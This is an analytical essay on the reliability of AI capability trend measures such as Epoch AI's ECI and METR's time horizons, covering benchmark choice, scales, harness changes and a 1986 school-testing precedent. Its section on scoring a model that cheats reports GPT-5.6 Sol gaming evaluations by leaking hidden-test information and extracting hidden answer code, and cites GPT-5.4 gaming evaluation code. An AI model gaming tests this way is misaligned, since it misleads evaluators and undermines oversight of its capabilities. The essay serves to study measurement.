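Revisions can also change the order of models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. On 1 September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. Both changes were well within the original intervals, so the first ranking was uncertain from the start.

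A newly released model's ECI value can change within weeks. In July, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 initial values of 159 and 161, according to The Decoder. By September, the values were 161.6 and 162.5. Comparing Opus 5's July value with Fable 5's September value would give a difference of 3.5 points, even though the September values differ by only 0.9. A trend line should therefore take all its values from the same edition. Artificial Analysis's version numbers make mixed editions easier to notice, whereas ECI values from different months look comparable.

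### The frontier in September 2026

These are the models that set a new record from GPT-5 onwards, with Epoch AI's values as of 1 September 2026. The 90% intervals in this edition come from refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
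| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by no more than 1.5 points, which is about five weeks of progress at the recent pace. Their intervals are about 6 points wide. The comparison is probably more precise than those widths suggest because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks, but revisions of one or two points could easily change the order.

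Later in September, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, close to its existing trend line. An unconfirmed report puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. A score of 174 would therefore be high but would not clearly break the trend, and it would need to be checked against the other models in the same edition before being added to the chart.

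## How far the index depends on its benchmarks and its scale

The ECI's trend line depends on which benchmarks go into the index and on the curve that converts their scores into capability. Ho and colleagues varied both in the original version of the index, using models released since 2023. On that version's scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

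### Refitting the index

To test how much the slope depends on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues dropped some at random, refitted the index and measured the slope again, repeating this 100 times. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64, or about 10 to 15 ECI points a year. This interval is about as wide as the one around the original trend line. It is consistent with a somewhat slower or faster rate, but a rate half or twice the median would be well outside it.

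Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 made a larger difference, lowering the slope by almost a quarter, to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46). The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 only shrank from 1.05 units to 0.99, so most of the drop comes from including earlier years, when models seem to have improved more slowly. Ho and colleagues consider the early values especially unreliable because they had data on only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022. Since the index's rate depends on the starting date, it helps to quote both.

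When Ho and colleagues accepted models with fewer benchmark results, most estimates stayed similar, but more models came out unexpectedly high or low. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also moved the estimates very little, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a new anchor should only shift the zero and resize the unit. It can affect the fit itself only through the mild penalty on large values.

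Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The two did similarly well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. Both were typically off by about ten percentage points, so the data are too noisy to show which shape is right.

The two shapes differ most near the ends. Going from 88% to 98% takes almost five times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60% on the S-curve, but the same amount on the straight line. This difference matters less for a long trend if most models have some scores in the middle of the range, where the shapes are similar. Ho and colleagues don't report a growth rate for the straight-line version, so its effect on the trend is unknown.

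### Benchmarks that developers report

AI developers may train their models for the benchmarks they advertise. To check for this, Ho and colleagues fitted the index separately to nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight developers had published a score and ten on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty.

Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the same benchmarks often produced a gap as large (p = 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the anchor), so the difference may be due to chance.

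This is mildly reassuring about the level of the index, but less so about its slope. Targeted training would change the slope only if its advantage grew over time, and an average over all models can't show whether it did. Published scores are also a rough guide to what developers train for, because training a model on competition mathematics will probably improve its results on mathematics benchmarks that the developer never reports.

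### Errors that all the benchmarks share

Dropping benchmarks at random shows how much the result depends on which of Epoch AI's benchmarks are included, but it can't reveal an error that they all share. Suppose leaked questions add 2 ECI points a year to the apparent progress on every benchmark. All 100 random subsets would give a slope 2 points a year too high, and they would agree with each other just as closely.

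Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, that benchmarks often lack realism, and that they cover only part of the work people pay for. A random subset of the collection will usually lean the same way. Finding out whether AI is improving at the same pace in other kinds of work would require adding benchmarks for that work.

### More than one kind of ability

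The ECI gives each model a single number, even though models can improve at different rates in coding, mathematics and image recognition. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham, who used nearly the same data and found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first roughly matches the index. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

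Ho and colleagues reply that a single number still predicts scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores, although they had already used those results to fit it.

Separate data also support a strong common factor. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Model rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks of different capabilities as between benchmarks of the same capability. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

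This is better evidence for a rough ordering of all models than for a fine ordering of the best ones. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Almost any test will rank the smallest of these below the largest, which makes rankings agree even if models of similar size have different strengths. The study also excluded tasks that take more than one exchange with the model, so it provides little evidence about long coding tasks.

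Adding dimensions to the index requires more data than are available. The four-axis extension of the ECI separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests, but it has scores for only about 6% of its model-benchmark pairs. Without added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones, repeated fits produced different sets of axes. The evidence that one number leaves something out is therefore good, but much stronger than the evidence about which numbers should replace it.

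A trend line can mislead when the mix of abilities being tested changes over time. Suppose models steadily gain 10 points a year in general knowledge and 18 in coding. An index that weights the two equally rises by 14 points a year. If the early benchmarks mostly test knowledge and the later ones mostly test coding, the slope will drift from near 10 towards 18, even though neither ability is improving faster. Random subsets of the benchmarks would usually show the same drift, because they contain the same shift from knowledge to coding.

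### Counting the same skill twice

Because the index uses one average score per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Suppose a model performs at a level of 150 on three benchmarks and 156 on a coding benchmark. The simple average is 151.5. Entering the coding benchmark as two halves raises the average to 152.4 without any new evidence. That increase of 0.9 points is equivalent to more than three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

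Something similar can happen unintentionally. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 64 benchmarks from Epoch AI's public data, including both FrontierMath and FrontierMath Tier 4, and both ARC-AGI and its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The benchmarks in each pair test similar skills, so a model that is unusually good at abstract puzzles gets credit for it twice. There are still good reasons to keep both, since they differ in difficulty and help connect old models with new ones.

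Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the index to individual questions instead, which would make arbitrary splits harmless. It would also require a new decision about weights, because MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, has about 16,000 questions and the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43. If every question counted equally, MMLU would have more than 370 times the weight of Tier 4.

The random-subset test gives some idea of how much benchmark weights affect the estimated rate of progress. Each refit dropped several benchmarks, and dropping one changes its weight from one to zero, as large a change as counting it twice. The slope usually stayed within about 20% of the original, so accidental double counting probably has a modest effect on the long-run rate. Double counting could still easily change the order of two models a point apart.

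### Benchmarks written to be hard for current models

People usually design new benchmarks to be difficult for the best models available, so benchmarks get harder as models improve. Ho and colleagues' estimates of benchmark difficulty and model capability both rose over time. A sceptic might suspect that the index rises only because the tests get harder.

The fit avoids the simplest version of this problem because models tested on a new benchmark also have scores on other tests. If models had stopped improving, new ones would score no higher than old ones on the harder benchmark, and the trend line would be flat.

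A less obvious bias can enter when authors use a current model to select their questions. Here is an invented case:

- Models A and B are equally capable, and each can solve 40 of 100 draft questions.
- Both can solve 25 of these. Another 15 are solvable only by A, and another 15 only by B.
- The authors test A and keep the 60 questions that it failed.
- On the finished benchmark, A scores about 0% and B scores 25%.

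If B came out a year after A, the benchmark would show a year of progress that never happened. The joint fit reduces this error because A and B also have scores on other benchmarks. But if every new benchmark leaves out questions that the best models of the day can answer, the errors all go in the same direction. Each generation looks too weak compared with the next, and the trend line is too steep throughout. Refitting the index on random subsets of the benchmarks can't detect this, because the remaining benchmarks have the same bias. A better check would be to refit it using only benchmarks whose questions were chosen without testing models on them.

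### The same scores on three scales

Even with perfect benchmarks, the scores would not determine whether progress is linear or exponential. Suppose a new frontier model comes out each year, and the four models score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. Here are three ways to turn those scores into a measure of capability:

| Year | Score | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
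| 0 | 2% | 130 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 12% | 140 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 50% | 150 | 4 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 88% | 160 | 8 | 2.00 |

Scale A uses the ECI's kind of formula, and the other two use different curves:

- Scale A: score = σ(0.2(A − 150))
- Scale B: score = 1 / (1 + (4/B)^2.885)
- Scale C: score = σ(2(C² − 3))

All three formulas give exactly the same scores, but capability rises steadily on scale A, doubles every year on scale B, and grows by less each year on scale C. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help to choose between the scales, because B and C are stretched or squeezed versions of A. Their curves can match any benchmark that A's can, using the same number of parameters.

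The nearly constant gain in ECI points is a real regularity in the data, since the fit uses no release dates. But calling it linear growth depends on the choice of scale, and someone who preferred scale B could call it exponential.

Some claims are the same on all three scales. The models keep their order, and the frontier reaches 50% on this benchmark in year 2. A sudden bend also remains after any smooth change of scale, so if the line abruptly becomes twice as steep on scale A, it does so on the other two as well. But a smooth change of scale can straighten a gradual curve or bend it the other way. With only a few record-setting models a year, it can be hard to tell a sudden bend from a gradual one, so a claim that progress has accelerated may depend on the choice of scale.

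### Hours have a natural unit

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it is measured in human working time, which has a true zero and a familiar unit. A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, whichever curve METR fits. If the horizon doubles, models can therefore do tasks that take people twice as long, within the limits of the estimate.

A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. Before its March 2026 correction, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes. The gain of 9 hours 10 minutes was larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it amounted to 1.4 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Few people would say that one update improved AI more than all the earlier work combined, so doublings seem a more sensible unit of ability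 than hours.

Even doublings are an imperfect unit. Human time is only a proxy for difficulty, and Fithian found that some doublings take much less improvement than others.

### A second scale from the same scores

Another way to test the ECI is to compare it with a capability scale built by a different method. Zhu built such a scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models to measure how fast AI prices are falling for a given level of quality.

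Zhu converts each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and fits a straight line for each benchmark. Ten anchor benchmarks, each with at least ten scores on either side of July 2024, link the older models to the newer ones. Zhu fits these first and keeps their values fixed while adding the other benchmarks, so that new benchmarks with few results can't distort the scale.

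Across 504 models, the resulting scale has a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI. This suggests that the overall pattern doesn't depend on the details of Epoch AI's method. It is weaker evidence that the data are sound, because both scales use scores collected by Epoch AI, and an inflated score would affect both.

The scale agrees less well with other evidence. Its rank correlation with LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers, is 0.70 across 69 models. Zhu also applied item response theory to the individual questions in five benchmarks, analysing each benchmark separately. The median rank correlation between these results and the general scale was 0.73. The correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10, so in these data a model's general capability is almost no help in predicting how well it solves them.

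### Why the frontier looks precisely measured

Zhu found that estimates were more precise for the strongest models than for the weakest, despite expecting saturation to have the opposite effect. The median standard error was 0.084 for the strongest fifth of models and 0.187 for the weakest fifth. This is mainly because developers and leaderboards test strong models on more benchmarks. The older, weaker end of the trend line may therefore be less certain than it looks.

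The result doesn't show that saturation is harmless, because Zhu's formula assumes the same noise in log-odds at every score. That noise amounts to about 11 percentage points at a score of 50%, but less than 1 point at 98%. The formula therefore treats scores near the ceiling and scores in the middle as equally informative. If wrong answer keys or differences in testing move high scores by more than a point, the standard errors at the frontier are too small.

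Zhu therefore measures saturation separately, counting a benchmark as saturated once at least half of the top tenth of models score within five points of perfect. Three benchmarks in the data meet this standard: the commonsense reasoning test HellaSwag in 2023, and the mathematics tests MATH Level 5 in 2025 and OTIS Mock AIME in 2026. The count falls to one with a two-point margin and rises to six with a ten-point margin.

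### Similar rankings, different distances

Zhu also tested whether models released in different years score differently on an anchor benchmark when their overall capability is the same. Such a difference could mean that newer models saw the questions in training, but models from different years also differ in many other ways. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed a difference, including MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande to set their original scale. Their comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks left out all six because they date from before 2024.

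Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 across 496 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.55 standard deviations on the rebuilt scale, compared with 1.48 on the original. This supports broad claims about progress over that period, although it concerns the average model and not the frontier.

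The distances between models changed much more. Zhu estimates that a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much on the original scale, but 1.6 times as much without the six benchmarks. Removing them also reduced the estimated annual fall in prices at constant quality from 59% to 32%. These figures treat the capability estimates as exact. Zhu's preregistered method, which allows for their uncertainty, shows a smaller change in the annual fall, from 40% to 29%, and that change could be due to chance.

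Two versions of a capability scale can rank models almost identically but differ in how far apart they place them. A high rank correlation between the versions is therefore not enough to show that one release was twice as large a step as another.

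## Changing how tests are run and scored

A trend line can shift even when the tasks stay the same, because the harness and the scoring rules also affect scores. School testers learned this in the 1980s, when a change in procedure caused a drop in reading scores that almost nobody believed was real.

### The 1986 reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government survey that tests national samples of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. In 1986, reading scores fell sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that scores in other subjects looked normal and that neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall. NAEP officials held back the results.

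*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out the changes in procedure since 1984 or estimate their effect from the existing data. NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to students in 1988. Suppose those students had averaged 290 on the 1984 version and 283 on the 1986 version. A decline in reading couldn't explain that gap, because both scores come from the same year. Testers would add 7 points to the 1986 results before comparing them with those from 1984.

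Zwick, Beaton and colleagues analyzed the real data in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They concluded that reading had declined only slightly from 1984 to 1986 and had recovered by 1988, according to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). On a scale from 0 to 500, the National Center for Education Statistics puts 17-year-olds at 289 in 1984 and 290 in 1988, and 9-year-olds at 211 and 212. Its trend line has no point for 1986.

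The most likely cause of the fall was that the 1984 questions appeared in a different context in 1986. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) attributes part of the fall to the order and surroundings of the questions. NAEP's technical documentation page *Context Effects* also mentions time pressure. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a separate panel of experts pointed out two other changes: students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. One panel member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as less phonics. Scores recovered by 1988, which makes her explanation less likely, since teaching methods rarely change and change back within four years.

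The gap between strong and weak readers also widened in 1986, and the panel suspected that the new procedure had hurt weaker readers most. In AI testing, a new procedure that affects old and new models' scores by different amounts changes the slope of the trend line as well as its level.

### Five models on two programs

METR moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, METR compared results from both programs for five models on the same TH1 tasks:

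| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The intervals around each pair of horizons overlap heavily. For GPT-4o, they run from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes on Vivaria and from 2.8 to 12.4 minutes on Inspect. But these intervals include uncertainty from the chance selection of tasks, and both programs ran the same tasks. METR therefore used a paired t-test, which takes the difference in a model's success rate between the two programs on each task and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain.

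GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third. Across all five models, 51 tasks had higher scores on Vivaria and 31 on Inspect, but only three individual tasks differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. METR also found no pattern among the outliers, so a few broken tasks probably don't explain the results.

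Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the five models' time horizons gives a doubling time of about 122 days on Vivaria and 105 on Inspect. The line is steeper on Inspect mainly because the horizon of GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, fell the most in the switch from Vivaria.

This doesn't show that Inspect generally disadvantages older models, because both models with significant differences came from OpenAI and the other three came from Anthropic. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. An effect that depends on the developer would mostly scatter points around the trend line, and would change its slope only if one company's models were concentrated at one end. On the larger TH1.1 suite, o3's difference disappeared, with horizons of 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. So the evidence for a lasting effect on the slope is weak.

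METR also uses different harnesses for different models. Before a full evaluation, it tries each new model on a small set of separate tasks and chooses a suitable harness, such as the general-purpose ReAct or the developers' own Claude Code and Codex. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but some of the measured progress may come from better harnesses.

### Three scores for a model that cheats

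In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon from the same set of runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the ReAct harness.

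Counting these attempts as failures or successes means making an assumption about whether Sol can solve the tasks honestly. Leaving them out isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, while the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours.

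The strictest and most lenient estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the TH1.1 rate since 2023. Under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, so it sets no record and adds no point to the frontier trend line. Under the lenient rule, it would set a record by a very large margin.

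The choice of scoring rule seems to have mattered less for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives horizons of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when exploits count as successes. The article is AI-generated, so its figures need checking. If they are right, the horizon doubled once between the two models under the standard rule and doubled more than four times when exploits counted as successes.

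How cheating is scored mostly affects recent models and can bend the trend line. If newer models increasingly cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly, the strict rule makes progress look too slow. If they couldn't have solved them, the lenient rule makes it look too fast. Undetected cheating also counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review, but a more capable model may find exploits that are harder to notice. According to METR, the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

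METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. Relying partly on the trend is reasonable in a safety assessment, but it would be circular to choose the estimate that best fits the trend and then cite it as evidence that the trend continued.

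### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it uses moves compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

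The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features the model's developer designed for this purpose.

OpenAI had tested a similar change in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

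OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official scores suggested, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show an even larger effect:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two headline scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness and 99.9% at high effort with the Provider Adapter. When both harnesses use maximum effort, the gap is 36 percentage points. Changing the effort setting moves Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, where the test has saturated.

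The new harness probably helped Astra more than Sol. If the scores are treated as success rates, the harness multiplied Sol's odds of success by about 4 and Astra's, at maximum effort, by about 40. This comparison is rough because OpenAI used the public games and its own version of the harness, but the difference is large. A complete trend line drawn with the Provider Adapter might therefore differ in shape from one drawn with the Standard harness.

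Mixing the two harnesses in one comparison is worse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison without a warning. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness and the effort setting accounted for 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain.

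ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. The Standard harness suits a trend line better because it stays the same, but it could handicap models more if developers increasingly train them to rely on retained reasoning. Fixed school tests have a similar problem. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes an unchanged science question about acid rain that became easier over the years, presumably because the news covered the subject more, not because students knew more science.

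### Correcting the answers

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after an AI-assisted review. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had described fatal errors in about a third of the problems, but the final count was 147 of the original 350, or 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5, and the other 19 faulty problems were in Tier 4.

The correction raised scores generally and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's announcement. A simple calculation shows how both can happen while the trend line still changes. Suppose 38% of the problems are faulty, as in Tier 4, and the errors are equally common among easy and hard problems:

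| Problems the model can solve | Score before correction | Gain from correction | Gain on an ECI-type scale (slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4 percentage points | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 31% | 19 percentage points | 4.0 points |
| 90% | 56% | 34 percentage points | 9.8 points |

The faulty problems multiply every model's score by 0.62, so correcting for them keeps the ranking the same but adds the most points to the strongest models. These are usually the newest, so the corrected trend line is steeper and more accurate.

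Mixing scores from the original and corrected versions exaggerates the rise where the trend line switches between them. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the original Tier 4 would have been about 61% on the corrected one, which would shrink the jump to Sol's 83% from 45 percentage points to 22. The correction would add only about 4 points to the score of an early model such as o4-mini, which got 6.3%.

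The corrected problems may still contain errors that favour AI models. An AI reviewer can spot a wrong answer key when it solves the problem correctly, but is less likely to notice one that matches its own mistake. Epoch planned a thorough human review before releasing the new scores, which should help if the reviewers also checked problems that the AI had not flagged.

### Running both versions on the same models

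The remedy in all four AI cases is the one NAEP used in 1988, which is to run the old and new procedures side by side and compare the results. Testers need several models for this, from different companies and both ends of the trend line. If METR had run only Opus 4.5 on both Vivaria and Inspect, it might have applied that model's 7% drop to GPT-4o and lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 8.6. With only Sonnet 4.5, it would have raised GPT-4o's horizon to 12.4 minutes. GPT-4o's measured horizon on Inspect was 6.0 minutes.

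If all the horizons change by about the same percentage, testers can adjust the old readings by that amount and keep the slope. If the change depends on a model's age or ability, they need to re-run enough old models to redraw the trend line.

A change in scoring doesn't always require new runs. Testers who kept the transcripts can apply a new rule on cheating even to a model that no longer exists. If Epoch changed only the reference answer to a problem, it can regrade the models' old answers. But if Epoch changed the question, or if METR closes a loophole that Sol used, the old transcripts can't show what the model would have done under the new conditions.

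A new harness requires new runs, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. Even an available model may lack features the harness needs, such as a way to preserve hidden reasoning. Saturation can also make new runs less informative. Astra already scores above 96% with the Provider Adapter at every effort setting, so a newer model's score of 99% would reveal little about whether the harness helped it more than it helped Astra.

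Kolen describes how NAEP split its assessment in two after 1986. The main assessment could change with the school curriculum, while a separate long-term assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. This worked partly because students improved so slowly. The average reading score of 17-year-olds stayed between 283 and 290 from 1971 to 2008. AI models can saturate a fixed test within a year or two, so testers have to keep linking new tests to old ones.

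Unlike NAEP, which could not retest the students of 1984 as they were that year, AI testers can retest a stored model unchanged. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so testers can keep copies and test the same models with every new harness. METR has already measured several, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. These models usually trail the frontier, so they are more useful for comparing old and new procedures in the middle of the trend line than at its newest end.

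## Whether progress sped up in 2024

Several analyses have concluded that AI progress became roughly twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI dates the change to 8 April 2024, when the pace of the ECI frontier rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The evidence for the recent rate is good, but the earlier rate is much less certain, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain too.

### Fitting a line that bends

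To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI fitted a line that can bend once:

capability = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the break point. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. The two halves meet at τ, so the formula allows a change of pace but no jump.

Ordinary least squares finds the best a, b and c for any given τ. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The data were the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025.

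A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch AI checked this with two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which fall as the fit improves and rise with each added parameter, so lower is better. The bent line scored lower on both (43.6 against 48.8 on AIC, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC). The AIC gap corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend.

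That ratio is probably too high. With only 17 points, the usual small-sample correction to AIC reduces it to about 4. AIC and BIC also both treat the break date as one ordinary parameter, although Epoch AI picked the best of 5,000 candidates. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

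### What the start date does

The regular ECI begins in 2023. Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021 for this analysis, but it warns that values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The table shows how the slopes change when the series of published values starts at a different model and the break stays at 8 April 2024. The first row reproduces Epoch AI's own result.

| First model in the data | Points a year before the break | Points a year after | Speed-up |
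|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 times |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 times |

Epoch AI says that leaving out the early data doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Every row does show a speed-up, and the later slope hardly changes. But the earlier slope varies by a factor of four. Only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus set records in the two years before the break, and with so few points, the first model in the data can change the earlier slope considerably.

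LLaMA-65B sets a record only in data that begin in 2023, because GPT-3.5 was stronger and came out a year earlier. Starting the trend line with LLaMA-65B makes early progress look fast. A line that starts with GPT-4 begins almost flat, because no other model improved on it much for about a year.

### How often the method gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, using the original version of the index and data from 2023 onwards. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for detecting a speed-up. In ECI points, the two slopes are about 8.4 and 16.4 a year. These are close to Epoch AI's results, but both analyses draw on the same collection of benchmark scores, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. When Ho and colleagues added models from before 2023, the factor fell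 to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

They also tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They invented models and benchmarks that improved over time, added noise, and tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Then they fitted the index to the scores and looked for a break. When the simulated models began improving twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise levels.

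When the simulated models improved at a constant pace, the method still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If the method always detects a real doubling of pace, it is about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely to report a speed-up when the pace has doubled as when it has stayed constant. A reported speed-up should then raise someone's estimate of the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 72%.

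The historical result, a factor of 1.95, fell slightly short of the alarm threshold of 2. In these simulations, a factor of 2 or more occurred by chance 38% of the time, so a factor of 1.95 or more must occur by chance at least that often. The error rate for the historical data may differ, because the simulations used invented noise and many more models. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm.

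### When the pace changed

The date of the break is even less certain than its size. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also applied the same method to METR's time horizons on TH1 and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

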